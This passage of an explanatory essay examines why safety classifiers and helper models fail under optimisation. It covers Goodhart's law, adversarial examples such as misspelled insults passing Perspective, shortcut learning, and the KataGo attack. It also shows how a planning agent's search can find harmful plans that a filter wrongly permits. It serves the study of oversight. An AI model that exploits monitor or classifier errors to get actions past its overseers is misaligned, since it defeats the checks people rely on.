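- Causal: someone changes M without changing G, as a teacher does by altering grades. Padding an insult with friendly words has the same effect on a toxicity score.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals takes advantage of the fact that someone is selecting for M.

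The plan example resembles the extremal case. The filter is usually right about the plans it permits, but it is wrong about every plan at the top of the profit ranking.

An imperfect proxy always has regressional error, but the error may do little damage. Suppose the proxy M is G plus noise, where G and the noise are independent normal variables with a mean of 0 and the same variance. The expected value of G for a given M is then M/2. An item with an M of 4 has an expected G of only 2, but that is still better than the expected G of 1 for an item with an M of 2. Selecting for a higher M therefore still raises the expected G, though by less than the increase in M.

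The outcome can be much worse if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the model M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and ξ is the error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the highest values of M, so selecting harder for the proxy makes the true result worse.

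Classifiers with the same average error rate can differ in how often they make very large errors. Llama Guard's scores for reworded refusals were nearly always accurate but occasionally wrong by more than 0.9, and a strong search would tend to select inputs that produce such errors.

### Why the errors exist

#### Fragile features

These calculations take the classifier's errors as given. One account of where they come from holds that classifiers learn patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can destroy. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as any function that assigns a number to an input. With labels y of −1 or 1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

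E[y f(x)] > 0

It is robust if the correlation survives the most damaging change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

The exact string "idiot" is a useful feature for detecting toxic comments, but it isn't robust, because one extra letter removes it. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor robust features.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered images very slightly so that a classifier put each one in a randomly chosen wrong class. They then trained a new classifier on these images, using the wrong classes as labels, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". The new classifier was right on 63.3% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary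 images.

In a harder version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%.

If this account is right, adversarial examples should transfer between models, because models trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the types of network that learned most from the altered images were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often. The TextBugger results also fit the prediction, since 23% to 38% of the comments generated to fool other models also fooled Perspective.

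Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared an attacked image classifier with copies trained from different random starting points. An attack that also changes the copies' outputs probably uses a pattern in the data, while one that affects only the original is what they call an adversarial bug. They built attacks that would not affect the copies, then cropped, flipped and recoloured the attacked images slightly. About 86% of these images returned to their correct class, compared with about 5% after ordinary attacks. Bugs made up a larger share of successful attacks when the permitted changes to the image were very small.

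*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how useful the fragile features are. It argues that if they are as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them. All of this evidence comes from images, so the theory applies to text only by analogy.

#### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the broader problem of shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on the training data and similar test data but fail when conditions change. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, and it failed when the shapes moved.

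Language models also rely on superficial cues. Geirhos and colleagues cite a test in which BERT had to find the correct line of argument and could beat chance by detecting the word "not". Its performance fell to chance when researchers removed such cues from the data set.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute adversarial examples at least partly to shortcut learning, so the two accounts overlap. But shortcuts should also cause errors on text that nobody has altered to fool the classifier, whenever the cue and the concept don't occur together. Perspective's high scores for "I am a gay man" and for negated hate fit this prediction. So does the attention-head study, in which one head strongly influenced RoBERTa's classifications of Jigsaw comments.

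The shortcut account also predicts that more data of the same kind won't help, because it will contain the same misleading cue, but that data which breaks the link between cue and label will. Vidgen and colleagues trained on contrast sets, which break this link, and their classifier's accuracy on HateCheck rose sharply, though they also changed other parts of the training data.

#### Contested labels

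Some instability may come from the labels instead of the model. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Delphi team had three crowdworkers assess whether a moral judgment was plausible and took the majority vote as the correct answer. Under this method, a two-to-one split gets the same label as a unanimous vote.

Suppose 60% of people think an action is wrong and 40% think it is acceptable. The chance that most of three randomly chosen raters will call it wrong is:

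0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If one panel of three labels the action and a different panel labels a paraphrase, the two labels will differ 46% of the time, even if the wording doesn't affect anyone's judgment. If 95% of people agree about the action, the labels will differ only 1.4% of the time. A model trained on such data could learn different verdicts for two phrasings only because different people rated them.

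This account predicts that flips will be common in questions that divide people and rare in clear cases. Language models' verdicts on Reddit dilemmas fit fairly well, since the verdicts that flipped most were those the models were already uncertain about, though a model's uncertainty is only a rough guide to human disagreement. The account can't explain why Perspective passed "idiiot", because hardly anyone would dispute that it is an insult. It also suggests a different remedy, which is to record the share of raters on each side of a question. This would at least show when a question is contested, which better training on one fixed label can't settle.

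### Predicting judgments and moral reasoning

A model could predict people's moral judgments perfectly and still reason badly about morality. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2026) compares such a model to a system that predicts how people answer mathematical questions. That system would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, without understanding mathematics. The paper treats Delphi as this kind of model, and Delphi's developers also say they trained it to predict people's ethical judgments.

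A predictor of moral judgments can fail in two ways. It can wrongly predict what people would say, which is the error that accuracy figures measure. It can also correctly predict a judgment that is itself mistaken, for instance because people respond to how a dilemma is framed. A search for plans that the predictor approves could find both kinds of error, and improving the prediction would remove only the first.

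Kilov's team tried to measure moral reasoning more directly. They asked models and people to identify what mattered morally in a situation, weigh it, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. On 12 scenarios from published research, 590 human assessors rated none of the six language models significantly worse than non-expert humans on any of these tasks. The comparison was demanding because it used only the best human answer to each scenario.

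Published scenarios tend to mention only relevant facts, and the models may have seen some of these scenarios in training. The team therefore wrote new ones that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Several models were now significantly worse than humans at finding the relevant facts. This would be expected if the models' skill depended partly on dilemmas being neatly presented. But the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind those of late 2026, and the team did not test whether rewording changed the models' conclusions.

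### From classifiers to capable agents

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI use a "helper" model to train or check a main system. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI argue that many of these proposals will fail if the helper has errors that the main system can exploit. They think the danger is greatest when the helper supplies the training signal, because training then rewards the main system for every error it finds. Even a fairly unsophisticated main system can find such errors, since simple optimisation methods can fool much more complex networks.

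A helper that only performs a final check is safer, but not completely safe. If a system fails the check, its developers will probably adjust the training and test again rather than abandon an expensive project. Each new attempt gives the system another chance to pass by mistake, as in the formula for repeated tries.

Gleave and colleagues' main evidence that high ability doesn't guarantee robustness comes from the board game Go. They trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Another version of the attack won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play.

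Subjective estimates from 2023 gave a 20% chance that someone would solve the robustness problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. The bar for a solution was fairly low, because the problem counted as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

#### An agent need not look for errors

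Attackers who misspell insults are trying to fool the classifier, but an AI agent may not be. Gleave and colleagues accept that the risk is lower when a system has little to gain from the mistakes of a helper model such as a classifier. They rate the incentive to exploit these mistakes as low for systems that learn by imitating human examples and high for those trained to maximise a learned reward.

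The plan example shows the limit of this reply. The planning system searched only for profit, and that search still led to the filter's errors. Even an agent that isn't trying to fool the filter is safe from this problem only if the actions that the filter wrongly permits are no more rewarding than the alternatives.

#### Limited optimisation

A system that searches less should find fewer errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the point in terms of extremal Goodhart: typical outputs stay in the range where the proxy works, and optimising too hard leads out of it. One way to limit the search is to draw a few options at random and take the best. If the planning system draws N of the 810 permitted plans with replacement, the chance that it chooses a harmful one is:

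1 − (800/810)ᴺ

This is about 5% for four plans, 12% for 10 and 71% for 100. Moderate selection can therefore be fairly safe even when harm is always profitable, which agrees with the overoptimisation curves for reward models. However, it yields a less profitable plan, which a company competing with less cautious rivals may not accept. The safe value of N also depends on how many harmful plans the filter has missed, which nobody knows in advance.

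#### Better models

More capable models may also learn better concepts. Gleave and colleagues note that training on large general data sets makes image classifiers more robust, and that many adversarial examples look like incompetence. KataGo, for instance, struggles with positions that require careful counting. A model that understood the subject properly might not make such mistakes. Similarly, the network with the right design and enough data learned to separate the two spheres perfectly.

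KataGo's defeats are a reason not to assume that this will happen automatically. Making a classifier robust can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. One of the best provably robust image classifiers of 2022 scored 84% on unaltered images, a level that ordinary classifiers had reached in 2018. Some newer safety judges, such as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, gave very stable verdicts when Zhou's team added misleading text, but that test involved no search.

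#### People make mistakes too

Human judgment can also be manipulated. Gleave and colleagues mention cult members who have given up their possessions, freedom and even their lives. They suggest that people may have adversarial examples too, which are hard to find because experiments on humans are expensive and nobody can inspect a brain the way an attacker can inspect a network.

If so, it would be unreasonable to reject a classifier merely because some input fools it. But it matters how hard that input is to find. A program can privately test thousands of variants on a classifier. A human reviewer shown that many would tire or become suspicious, and a colleague might judge the same text differently.

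A human reviewer can also act as a second filter. Suppose a reviewer checks all 810 permitted plans and, like the classifier, misses 5% of harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one harmful plan gets past both falls to about 40%. A third independent check of the same quality would reduce it to about 2.5%. But if the same misleading description gets all 10 harmful plans past all three checks, the planning system will still choose one of them.
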